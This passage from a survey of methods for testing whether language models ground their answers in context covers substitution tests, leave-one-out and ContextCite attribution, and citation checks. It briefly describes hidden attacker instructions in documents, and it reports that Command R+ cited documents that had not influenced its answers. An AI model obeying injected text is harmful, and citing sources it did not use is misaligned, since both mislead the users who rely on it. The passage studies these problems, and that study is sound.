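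Success on such a task is strong evidence that the model used the context, but the blind score is low partly because the marking is strict. A task has about 17 requirements on average, and the model fails if it misses one. When Zhong and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 at a lower setting, it met 76.0% of requirements but completed only 22.6% of tasks. They classify more than half of the requirements as rules of form or procedure, such as a prescribed label. A model without the context might meet a fair number of requirements and still score near zero, so the blind score of 0.9% doesn't show that every part of a successful answer came from the context.

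### Able to ignore the input

A high blind score doesn't prove that a model ignores its input, because a model that can answer without the input may still use it when given it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of language inference, goes some way toward the conclusion that models do ignore it, taking above-chance baselines to suggest that models learn to exploit the clues that make such scores possible.

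Srikanth and Rudinger tested this directly. They took items that a simple model could solve from clues in the wording, usually from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new one puts her in the Sahara, which implies it. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same label both times.

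They applied this to 600 items and a RoBERTa model that they had trained on full items. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% on most types of edit, but only 42% on items that they changed from neutral to implied. A RoBERTa model trained only on hypotheses had reached 70% on ordinary SNLI items, so the hypotheses contained many clues to the answer. The model trained on full items still used the premise in most cases.

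Elazar and colleagues explain why neither version of the experiment can establish whether a model uses the premise. A partial-input baseline trains a different model, so its results describe the data rather than the model being tested. A blind run uses the right model but, like other no-context runs, may give it an unfamiliar kind of input. They prefer to replace the premise with one from another item chosen at random, which almost always makes the premise and hypothesis unrelated, and then count how often the model changes its verdict.

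On this test, reliance on clues varied mainly with the dataset. Giving GPT-3 more worked examples raised its accuracy but made its verdicts change less often when the premise was swapped for a random one. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the examples helped it use the premise. The test is lenient, though, because a model could notice that a random premise is off-topic without reading it closely.

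Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. But they also write that a system whose outputs don't change when the image is removed is by definition not grounding its reasoning in the image. This is too strong, because a model may use an image that only confirms what the text suggests.

A low blind score doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a version of SNLI with one code word hidden in the premise and another in the hypothesis, which reveal the label only when combined. A baseline that sees half of the item can't use them, but a model that sees the full item can score perfectly without understanding a sentence. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in TsT, which can't detect clues that involve the missing image.

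The gap between the two accuracies is also a net figure, equal to gains minus losses. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point about a related comparison. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without the images and 70 with them. The images may have corrected 30 answers and spoiled 10, which would mean they changed the result on 40 questions, though the scores differ by only 20. The other 40 correct answers were the same in both runs. To find out whether the model used the images for those, the tester would have to change each image so that a different answer became correct, and see whether the model gave that answer.

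## Documents that contradict what the model learned

A tester can run the same test with a text document as with an edited image. For the question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the tester can change the year in the passage from 1932 to 1923 and ask again. If the model answers "1923", the year almost certainly came from the passage, because the model would be very unlikely to produce it otherwise. If it answers "1932", the year came from memory, or possibly from the wording of the question, because the passage no longer contains it. Removing the passage can't separate the passage from memory as sources, because a model that remembers the date will answer "1932" with or without the passage.

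A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the context contradicts what the model learned. This can only happen if the model has learned an answer, so a careful tester first asks the question without any context. As with any comparison of two passages, an answer taken from the false passage doesn't prove that the model used the true one.

### Entity substitution and the memorization ratio

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this idea with a procedure called *entity substitution*. A program finds questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another name or number, usually of the same type. In one example, about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the program changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about a declaration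 of war, but the model still answered "Germany".

Longpre and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly from the unedited passage. After the edit, it can give the original answer, the substitute or something else. If $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitutes, the *memorization ratio* is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Suppose a model reads 100 edited passages and gives 30 original answers, 60 substitutes and 10 other answers. Its ratio is 30/90, or 0.33. The ratio leaves out the 10 other answers, so a model with 3 original answers, 6 substitutes and 91 other answers would also score 0.33, although it followed only 6 of the 100 passages.

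A large share of answers can be neither the original nor the substitute. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) restates one of the 2021 results as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes, a ratio of 0.27. The remaining 36% were other answers, even though the model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit.

Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers. Nineteen did not appear in the passage. For example, after an edit made the passage define "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Seven were unrelated phrases from the passage, and five were different answers that were also correct. Eight were the original answer or the substitute in a form that the strict scoring missed, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros".

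Some of this disruption comes from editing the passage at all. When they replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model gave a third answer at least 15% of the time, although nothing in the passage had become false. (The true rate is lower, because 40% of the third answers they sampled were also variants of the original name.)

The ratio also depends on how much the model has memorized. Longpre and colleagues mainly used T5, a language model that they trained further on question answering. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from that training and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. The ratio may have been lower on new questions because the model had no competing answer to recall, rather than because it read those passages more carefully. On questions from the training, the ratio rose from below 15% for the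 smallest T5 model to at least 50% for the largest, which has 11 billion parameters.

### Training with better retrieval

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that can read up to 100 retrieved passages, and made the substitution in all of them. The ratio fell to 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. Their other results suggest that the ratio was low because the model was trained with many passages, rather than because it read many during the test. On the first set, a model trained with 100 passages per question had a ratio of only 1.5% when they tested it with a single passage. A model trained and tested with one passage had a ratio of 14.1%.

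During training, the passages contained the answer for 88.7% of questions when the search returned 100 passages, but for only 48.5% when it returned one. A model probably learns to rely on memory if it often has to answer without the evidence, and to copy from the passages if they nearly always contain the answer.

Memory mattered more when the passages disagreed with each other. Chen and colleagues replaced the original answer with a substitute in a random half of the passages that mentioned it. The model gave the original answer to 52% of questions and the substitute to 25%. They conclude that the model uses memory to break ties. But the substitutes were random names or dates, which may have looked implausible next to the originals. When the alternative answer was more realistic, such as one from an outdated document, the preference for the original weakened.

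Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model understood the sentences it took its answers from. One passage reports that the 1995 Bills, an American football team, won their division. They changed "won" to "did not win", so that the passage no longer answered when the team last won. When they negated every relevant sentence in the 100 passages for a question, the model still gave the original answer 71% of the time. When they put the verbs in the future tense instead, it did so 87% of the time. A model can therefore do well on entity substitution by copying whichever date appears near the right words. The substitute answer depends on the passage, but it is weaker evidence that the model understood it.

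### One model, several levels of reliance

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five recent models on 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions mostly about films, books and other creative works. For each question, a program wrote a sentence stating a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film. Jeripity Venkata used monthly Wikipedia page views for each question's subject as a proxy for the models' certainty, and divided the questions into three equal groups, with 27–373, 379–2,864 and 2,893–492,490 views.

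The "regimes" are three situations that he thinks researchers have confused. In the first, the model reads a single document. In the second, it gives its own answer before it receives the document. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The last column uses a sample of 100 questions.

| Model | Document alone | Prompt repeats the model's earlier answer | Earlier answer is a separate turn | Instruction to use own knowledge |
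|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When a single-turn prompt included GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model followed the false sentence in 98.2% of cases. When that answer appeared as a separate turn in the conversation, the rate fell to 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation. But the second prompt also began with a warning that a new source disagreed, so the wording may account for part of the drop.

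In the multi-turn conversations, the models also followed the false sentence less often when its subject was more popular. GPT-5.5 followed it for 94.6% of the least popular subjects and 71.0% of the most popular ones, and Llama 4 Maverick did so for 84.6% and 53.8%. Du and colleagues likewise found lower susceptibility for names a model had seen often in training. However, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so in many cases the false sentence did not contradict a correct answer the model had learned. In the single-turn version, Llama followed the false sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had previously answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly.

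The instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the document essentially 100% of the time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%. These overall figures appear to leave out answers that matched neither source. The paper's separate results by popularity average about 6% for Gemini and 41% for Llama, compared with overall figures of 11.8% and 50.6%.

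Much of this swing comes from the models following instructions, which is desirable, but it makes it very hard to describe a model's reliance on context with a single number. The models' order also changed from one prompt to another, whereas it should have stayed roughly the same if reliance were a fixed trait. Of the models tested, DeepSeek followed the document least often after giving its own answer in an earlier turn, but most often when the instructions told it to use its own knowledge. Gemini followed the document in 96% of the multi-turn conversations but seldom did so when told not to. A figure for reliance should therefore include the prompt that produced it.

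Jeripity Venkata also argues, less convincingly, that his three regimes resolve contradictions between earlier studies. He reports that the models of Longpre and colleagues ignored the document about 47% of the time, but in the results that Chen and colleagues restate, 47% of answers followed the document and only 17% came from memory. He attributes the difference between the old and new results to document quality, but he did not vary quality in his own experiments, and those studies also used very different models.

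### Filler text and phrasing

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found similar instability in 31 open models from four families. Their main test begins with a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asks for the capital of Poland. They ran 47,299 versions of this test covering 218 countries, and also tested facts about athletes, books, companies and languages. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often.

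A low rate of memorized answers can mean that a model never learned the answers, rather than that it follows its context. When asked who wrote a book, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters gave no correct answers even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no memorized answer for a false statement to contradict. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had usually learned the answers to questions about capitals, so those results reflect a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned.

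Fouilhé and colleagues then inserted 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the share of answers that followed the statement rose from 29% to 93%. When the same text came before the statement instead, the share was 41%. Text about plant cells is no evidence that London is the capital of Poland, so these changes are an effect of the prompt's layout.

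The filler raised the share for the larger Pythia models and a few others, but lowered it by up to 28 points among the Qwen3 models and 39 points among the Ministral-3 models. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating it, the share rose in all 31 models, with a median gain of 19 points. Coherent support therefore has a more consistent effect than added length. For some Pythia models, though, unrelated text also raises the share, so a tester who tried only the fluent passage could have attributed the increase to its content.

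Changing how the prompt asked for the capital could have an even larger effect. With the usual question, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital. When the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", the model gave the memorized capital 95.0% of the time. Without "Of course", which arguably invites the well-known answer, the same unfinished sentence still produced it 71.0% of the time. The models received raw text without the usual chat formatting, so the exact figures may not apply to an ordinary conversation. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* studies a related question, how the expression of a belief affects whether a model accepts it.

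### True statements about something else

A search for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 may find a passage that correctly gives the figure for 2016. Most retrieval errors, like this one, don't involve planted falsehoods. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares true but misleading passages like this with false ones. Its benchmark has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short passages. One gives the correct answer, one makes a true statement about a different time, place or person, and one falsely gives the value from that statement as the answer to the question. Both misleading passages therefore point to the same wrong option, called the lure.

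Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, counting only questions that each model had answered correctly without a passage. On average, the models chose the lure in 29.3% of cases when given the true but irrelevant passage and in 75.4% when given the false one. With the irrelevant passage, OLMo-2-13B chose the lure in 72.8% of cases, while the other five models averaged 20.6%.

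Some of the initial correct answers were probably guesses. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues required a model to answer correctly under three different orders of the options. This removed more than a third of the questions the models had supposedly known. The models still made many errors on the remaining questions. The average lure rates across the three orders were 17.6% for irrelevant passages and 57.9% for false ones.

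Adding the correct passage reduced the errors caused by irrelevant passages to 0.9%, but false passages still misled the models in 21.0% of cases. This makes sense because an irrelevant passage, which is true of a different year, doesn't conflict with the correct one, while a false passage does. The models chose the lure 38.1% of the time when the false passage came before the correct one and 3.9% when it came after. In these prompts, the first passage was also the closest to the question, so the experiment can't show whether its position in the list or its distance from the question caused the difference.

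Wang and colleagues next told the models to answer only from applicable context, not to correct it with outside knowledge, and to abstain if the context was missing or conflicting. When the prompt contained only an irrelevant passage, lure choices fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. The passage did not support those correct answers, so the models must have remembered or guessed them, and abstaining is an improvement for a user who wants only grounded answers.

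The harm is clearer when the correct passage is available, where the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%. With the correct and false passages together, the models abstained as instructed only 44.5% of the time. With the false passage alone, where following the context means choosing the lure, the instruction slightly reduced that choice, from 75.4% to 69.4%. The instruction made the models more cautious in general, not more reliable at following the context.

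### Answering with the evidence and abstaining without it

Chen and colleagues changed passages so that they no longer supported any answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built a benchmark, PFaithBench, around this kind of edit. Each question comes with one passage that has enough evidence to answer it and another in which a small edit has removed the key information. The model is told to use only the passage, so it should answer in the first case and say that it doesn't know in the second.

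Let $y^+$ be the response to the complete passage and $y^-$ the response to the edited one. Each response is correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). The main measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{over-answering}&=P(y^-\in\{C,W\})\\
\text{over-abstention}&=P(y^+=\mathrm{IDK})\\
\text{leakage}&=P(y^-=C)\\
\text{strict pair accuracy}&=P(y^+=C\ \text{and}\ y^-=\mathrm{IDK})
\end{aligned}$$

A model that always answers and one that always abstains both score zero on strict pair accuracy. "Leakage" refers to knowledge from the model's memory. A correct answer after the evidence is removed suggests that the model already knew it, but a lucky guess from the remaining clues would also count as leakage.

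Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, and 35 had substantially more trouble with over-answering than with over-abstention. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on had the highest accuracy on the complete passages, at 81.4%, but it abstained on only 43.4% of the edited ones and got both halves of a pair right 33.8% of the time. Olmo-3-7B, by contrast, abstained on 87.8% of the edited passages but answered only 37.9% of questions correctly from the complete ones, for a pair accuracy of 32.4%. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on had the highest pair accuracy, at 64.4%.

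An ordinary benchmark might test answering and abstaining on different questions, so a model could learn to recognise the type of question instead of checking the evidence. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by training Llama-3.1-8B on data where questions that needed several facts always came with enough evidence and questions that needed one fact never did. After training, the model abstained on 61.7% of the single-fact questions even when the evidence was there, up from 6.0%. It also answered 63.4% of the multi-fact questions when the evidence was missing.

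One part of PFaithBench uses passages that contradict real-world facts. Gemma-4-31B answered 85.5% of questions correctly from the real versions and only 42.1% from the contradictory ones. It abstained on 13.3% of the contradictory ones, so about 45% of its responses to them were wrong answers. The scoring doesn't separate answers from memory from misreadings. In another study, models followed a single false sentence nearly 100% of the time. The two studies tested different models, but the contrast suggests that results from one-sentence documents may not hold for longer passages.

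### What the three designs reveal

Suppose the model is again told to answer only from the passage and is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The table shows how a model with each of four simple habits would answer under each kind of edit.

| Habit | Passage falsely gives 1923 | Passage correctly gives another bridge's year | Passage gives no year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying any year in the passage | "1923" | The other bridge's year | Nothing to copy |
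| Answering from memory | "1932" | "1932" | "1932" |
| Always abstaining | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
| Answering only if the passage does | "1923" | Abstains | Abstains |

Substituting a different year shows whether the model answers from the passage or from memory when they disagree, but a passage about another bridge is needed to distinguish careful reading from copying. If testers count only how often the model gives the other bridge's year, a model that ignores every passage and answers from memory gets a perfect score. Deleting the year from the passage exposes that model, and asking the same question with the complete passage exposes a model that always abstains. Each test misses a failure that another catches, so the best evidence of grounding is correct responses to all of them on the same questions.

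### Whether a model should follow a false document

One objection to substitution is that the edited passages are unnatural. A passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 still contains many details that fit Germany, which may be good reason for a model not to rely on it. Longpre and colleagues rated 84% of their ordinary substitutions as grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. They also made deliberately absurd substitutions, such as replacing a date with the name of an organisation. When they replaced a date or number with a name in questions similar to the training data, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. They suggest this could offer some protection against misinformation, so it should not be counted simply as a failure to use the passage.

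The same problem affects newer tests. Abbas and colleagues found that a model is more likely to keep its original answer when the false date is far from the true one. Some false answers in Jeripity Venkata's study were absurd too. One sentence named an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a present-day American senator.

More coherent documents reduce the problem. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) chooses a false alternative to the model's own answer and has ChatGPT write a new passage supporting it. For example, if the model names Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of DeepMind, the passage might give evidence for Jeff Dean instead. The passage has fewer leftover details that point to the old answer because ChatGPT writes all of it around the new one. Jeripity Venkata reports that models followed such passages about 96% of the time when they had no other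 source. This is consistent with the increase that Fouilhé and colleagues found in all 31 models with fluent passages.

Tests on real documents raise further doubts about the older results. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compared two artificial datasets with DRUID, a collection of claims and documents retrieved from real sources. On the artificial data, models relied much more on evidence that supported a claim than on other evidence. On DRUID, the researchers rarely saw "context repulsion", in which a passage makes a model less likely to give the answer it supports. They attribute the difference partly to how the artificial data was made. Language models had written many of the claims and supporting passages in one dataset, so the evidence tended to agree with what models already remembered.

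So substitution tests probably exaggerate how often models resist ordinary documents. They can still show where a particular answer came from if the false answer is plausible and the model knew the true one. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that the number of edits to a subject's entry in a public database had no such effect, but his questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film. If changeable facts are harder to override, that is unfortunate, because people most need current documents for those facts.

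The second objection is that resisting a false document may be the better behaviour, depending on what the user wants. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final will have learned that Argentina are the champions, and should accept a document reporting that Spain beat them. It should not accept a false statement that an attacker has planted in a web page. The model may be unable to distinguish the two cases reliably from the text alone. If a lawyer asks what a contract's terms are, however, the model should report them even if they are surprising, because the question is about the document.

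A test can measure grounding without settling which behaviour is better. A model that answers "Germany" despite the edited passage gives a true answer that isn't grounded in that passage, and a user may reasonably prefer that answer. A lower memorization ratio, even zero, therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better model overall. Training a model to follow any passage would lower the ratio but also make the model easier to deceive.

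*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) avoids the dilemma by using substitution for a different purpose. It alters real documents so that a model can't answer questions about them from memory, and uses them to collect training examples of reasoning from the text. The training is meant to teach the model to work with documents, not to change how it resolves conflicts between a document and what it remembers.

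When the document and the model's memory disagree, the most helpful response is often to report both. A model could answer that the passage names Taiwan but is probably wrong, because the United States actually fought Germany. The exact-match scoring that Longpre and colleagues used would count this answer as neither the original nor the substitute, so the memorization ratio would leave it out.

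## Removing one source at a time, and testing citations

A no-context run can show that a set of retrieved passages changed an answer, but it can't show which passage did. To find out, a tester can remove one passage at a time and rescore the original answer. For an answer $y$, a question $x$ and a context $C$ made up of sources $s_1,\dots,s_d$, the *leave-one-out* score of source $s_i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=\log p(y\mid x,C)-\log p(y\mid x,C\setminus\{s_i\})$$

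A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. Removing one source at a time uses the same formula as PMI, except that the other sources stay in the prompt for both runs. *ATTRIBOT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes this method as perhaps the simplest and most interpretable way to define a source's importance. It takes a lot of compute, because $d$ sources require $d+1$ runs.

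### Repeated evidence

Leave-one-out scoring fails when two sources contain the same fact. Suppose a memo and a staff email both give 14 March as a warehouse's closing date. With both in the prompt, the model gives "14 March" a probability of 0.95. If the tester removes either one, the other still supplies the date, and the probability is 0.94. Each source therefore scores log(0.95/0.94), about 0.01, as if neither mattered. But if the tester removes both, the probability falls to 0.002, and the pair scores log(0.95/0.002), about 6.16.

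Now suppose the memo says only that the warehouse is Unit 7, and the email lists closing dates for hundreds of numbered units. The model needs both documents to find the date. The table gives the probability of "14 March" in each case (the numbers are invented).

| Sources in the prompt | Each source gives the date | The answer needs both sources |
|---|---|---|
| Memo and email | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Memo only | 0.94 | 0.002 |
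| Email only | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| Neither | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When the answer needs both sources, each one scores 6.16, and the scores add up to twice the effect of removing the pair. When each source gives the date on its own, the scores add up to almost zero. The tester can tell which case applies only by running all four combinations of the two sources. The number of combinations doubles with each additional source, so 20 sources have more than a million.

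### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tries a small random sample of the combinations instead. It splits the context into sentences and makes shortened contexts by keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. The model then rescores its original answer with each shortened context.

Let $v_i$ be 1 if a shortened context keeps sentence $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original answer. ContextCite converts this probability to log-odds, $g(v)=\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1 and a straight line can. It then looks for weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ that predict the log-odds from the sentences present, by minimising

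$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(g(v^{(j)})-b-\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i v_i^{(j)}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

over the $n$ shortened contexts. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to exactly zero, which suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$.

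In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 shortened versions of the article and found two sentences that mattered. The answer's log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a weighted sum describes this case well.

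It describes the warehouse example less well. An ordinary linear fit to the four runs, without the penalty, gives the memo and the email a weight of 4.58 each. This improves on 0.01 because it shows that both sources matter. But the weights are also 4.58 when the answer needs both sources, so they don't show whether one is enough. When each source gives the date, the fit predicts that removing one lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.64, but the actual probability barely changes.

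The problem gets worse when more sentences repeat the same fact. If five sentences contain it, a random half of the context excludes all five only once in 32 tries on average. There is about a 36% chance that none of 32 shortened contexts excludes all five, which would leave ContextCite with no evidence that the fact mattered. With ten such sentences, the chance is 97%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear model fails when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few shortened contexts to check its predictions. This would catch the bad fit in the two-source example, but it wouldn't help if no shortened context excluded every copy.

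### How accurate the scores are

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with two measures. The *top-k drop* is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scoring sentences together. The *linear datamodeling score* is the rank correlation between the actual effects of random removals and the effects predicted from the scores. They tested two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and scored each sentence of an answer separately.

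With 32 shortened contexts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scoring, source-answer similarity, and measures based on the model's gradients and attention. (For $k=1$ it can at best tie with leave-one-out, which finds the largest single drop by construction.) Its predictions also correlated well with the effects of new random removals. Both evaluations use removal to judge a removal-based method, so they test whether ContextCite estimates dependence accurately, not whether dependence is the right thing to measure.

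The number of runs ContextCite saves depends on the length of the context. News articles in the test averaged 32 sentences, so leave-one-out scoring would take about as many runs as ContextCite. Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences, and for those ContextCite needed about a fifth as many runs as leave-one-out scoring would. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes 32 times as much compute as writing the answer, but the runs can be done in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every sentence of the answer.

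ContextCite's clearest practical success was in finding instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. It ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. This is a favourable case, since a successful attack has one strong cause that nothing else in the document repeats. In one example counted as a miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, instead of to the attacker's text. The model still refused after the attacker's text was removed, so ContextCite had found the real cause.

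Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to select the sentences on which an answer most depended, then asked the model whether those sentences alone supported it. These verdicts predicted whether the answer was correct much better than verdicts based on the whole context. The method also makes sense as a test of grounding, because it requires both dependence and support, as the definition does. It would still miss a supporting sentence if the model could supply the same fact without it.

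Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. The scores are also subject to prefix leakage, so ContextCite may find no source in the document for a person's age if the answer has already given the year of birth.

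### Cheaper approximations

AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues' method, aims to compute the leave-one-out score faster. Its first shortcut is to store and reuse calculations, which saves about half the work without changing the score. This is possible because a language model processes text from left to right, so removing the tenth sentence doesn't affect the calculations for the first nine.

The other shortcuts are approximations. AttriBoT can first score whole paragraphs by removing each one, then score individual sentences only within the few highest-scoring paragraphs. On questions from HotpotQA, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. AttriBoT can also use a small model from the same family to rescore the large model's answer, which takes about a ninth of the compute when the small model has 8 billion parameters and the large one has 70 billion. The small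 model can instead discard the less important sources before the large one scores the rest. When it discarded half the sources, it kept 90% of those that mattered. Liu and colleagues report that combinations of these methods can run more than 300 times faster than exact scoring, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer.

AttriBoT approximates the leave-one-out score, so it also fails when evidence is repeated. If two copies of a fact are in the same paragraph, removing the paragraph shows their joint effect, but removing either sentence alone shows no effect. A tester who compared the two results could notice the repetition. If the copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score close to zero, and AttriBoT may discard them. As with any separate scorer, the small model's dependence on the document may differ from the large model's.

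AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), requires no new removals once it is trained. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens whenever the model produces a new one. In some models, the average of these weights over all heads is a poor guide to influence, because the heads do different things. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about field goals in an American football game, one head gave high weights to the three distances in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

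AT2 therefore learns how far to trust each head. With $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ for the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $s_i$ while the model writes the answer, the score is

$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Training fits the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ to best predict the effects of random removals on a set of examples. Scoring the sources for a new answer then requires only the attention weights, which the model has already computed. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every answer, with much less computation. It might also handle repeated evidence better than leave-one-out scoring does, since a head can attend to both copies of a fact. But AT2 only predicts the effect of removal, so a tester checking an important answer should still remove the top sources and measure the change.

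### Citations that had no influence

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources as it writes, which takes much less computation than any of these methods. A citation is meant to show where a statement came from, and it can be wrong about that even if the source supports the statement. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. As Wallat and colleagues point out, those documents can't have influenced the answer.

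Wallat and colleagues tested a system that at least has the documents in its prompt when it writes. They used a compressed version of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, trained specifically for RAG. They gave it 1,444 questions that people had typed into Google, with five Wikipedia passages for each. In Cohere's procedure, the model predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

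Next, Wallat and colleagues took a short cited phrase from an answer, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added it to the end of a different document and ran the model again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so a model that cites sources for their content should have no new reason to cite that document. They repeated this with three kinds of document and looked at the 63–70% of answers in which the phrase reappeared.

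| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is the rate at which Command R+ cited a relevant document after the researchers had planted a phrase in it. The experiment doesn't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

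The 12% result for random documents is easier to interpret than the 57% result for relevant ones. A random document has nothing to do with the question, so the planted phrase is the most likely reason the model cited it. Evidently, matching words can be enough to attract a citation. A relevant document, however, may have contained real support that the model hadn't cited the first time. To separate this explanation from word matching, a tester would need to run the model again without planting anything and count how often it cited the document. Wallat and colleagues don't report such a control.

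A citation to the planted phrase also doesn't show that the *answer* came from memory. The document that the model originally cited was generally still in the prompt, so Command R+ could have taken "Emperor penguin" from it and then cited every document that contained the words. The answer would then be grounded even though the citation to the planted document was wrong, and the output would look the same as if the model had post-rationalised. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

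A more direct test of a citation is to remove the cited document and check whether the model still makes the statement. If it does, the tester should also remove any other documents that contain the same fact before concluding that the citation is unfaithful. If the model still makes the statement after that, it can produce it from memory, but it may still have used the cited document when it was in the prompt.

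### Asking a model what it used

A system could also state whether its answer depended on the information it received. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test how accurate such statements are in *Did the Model Use That?* Each question comes with a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, that points to a particular answer. The model answers, then adds a final line naming whatever it relied on, or "none".

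To find out whether the information really had influenced the answer, Zhou and colleagues removed it and asked the same model the question four more times. Let $a$ be the original answer, $a_s$ the answer that the information points to, and $c$ the number of the four new answers that match $a_s$. Then the information is

$$\begin{cases}\text{influential} & \text{if } a \text{ matches } a_s \text{ and } c\le 1\\ \text{not influential} & \text{if } a \text{ does not match } a_s \text{ or } c\ge 3\\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

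This method doesn't need token probabilities, so it works for commercial models. Its labels are noisy when the model is unsure of the answer. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time on its own, the method, using four samples, labels the suggestion influential in 31% of cases, not influential in another 31%, and leaves the rest unscored.

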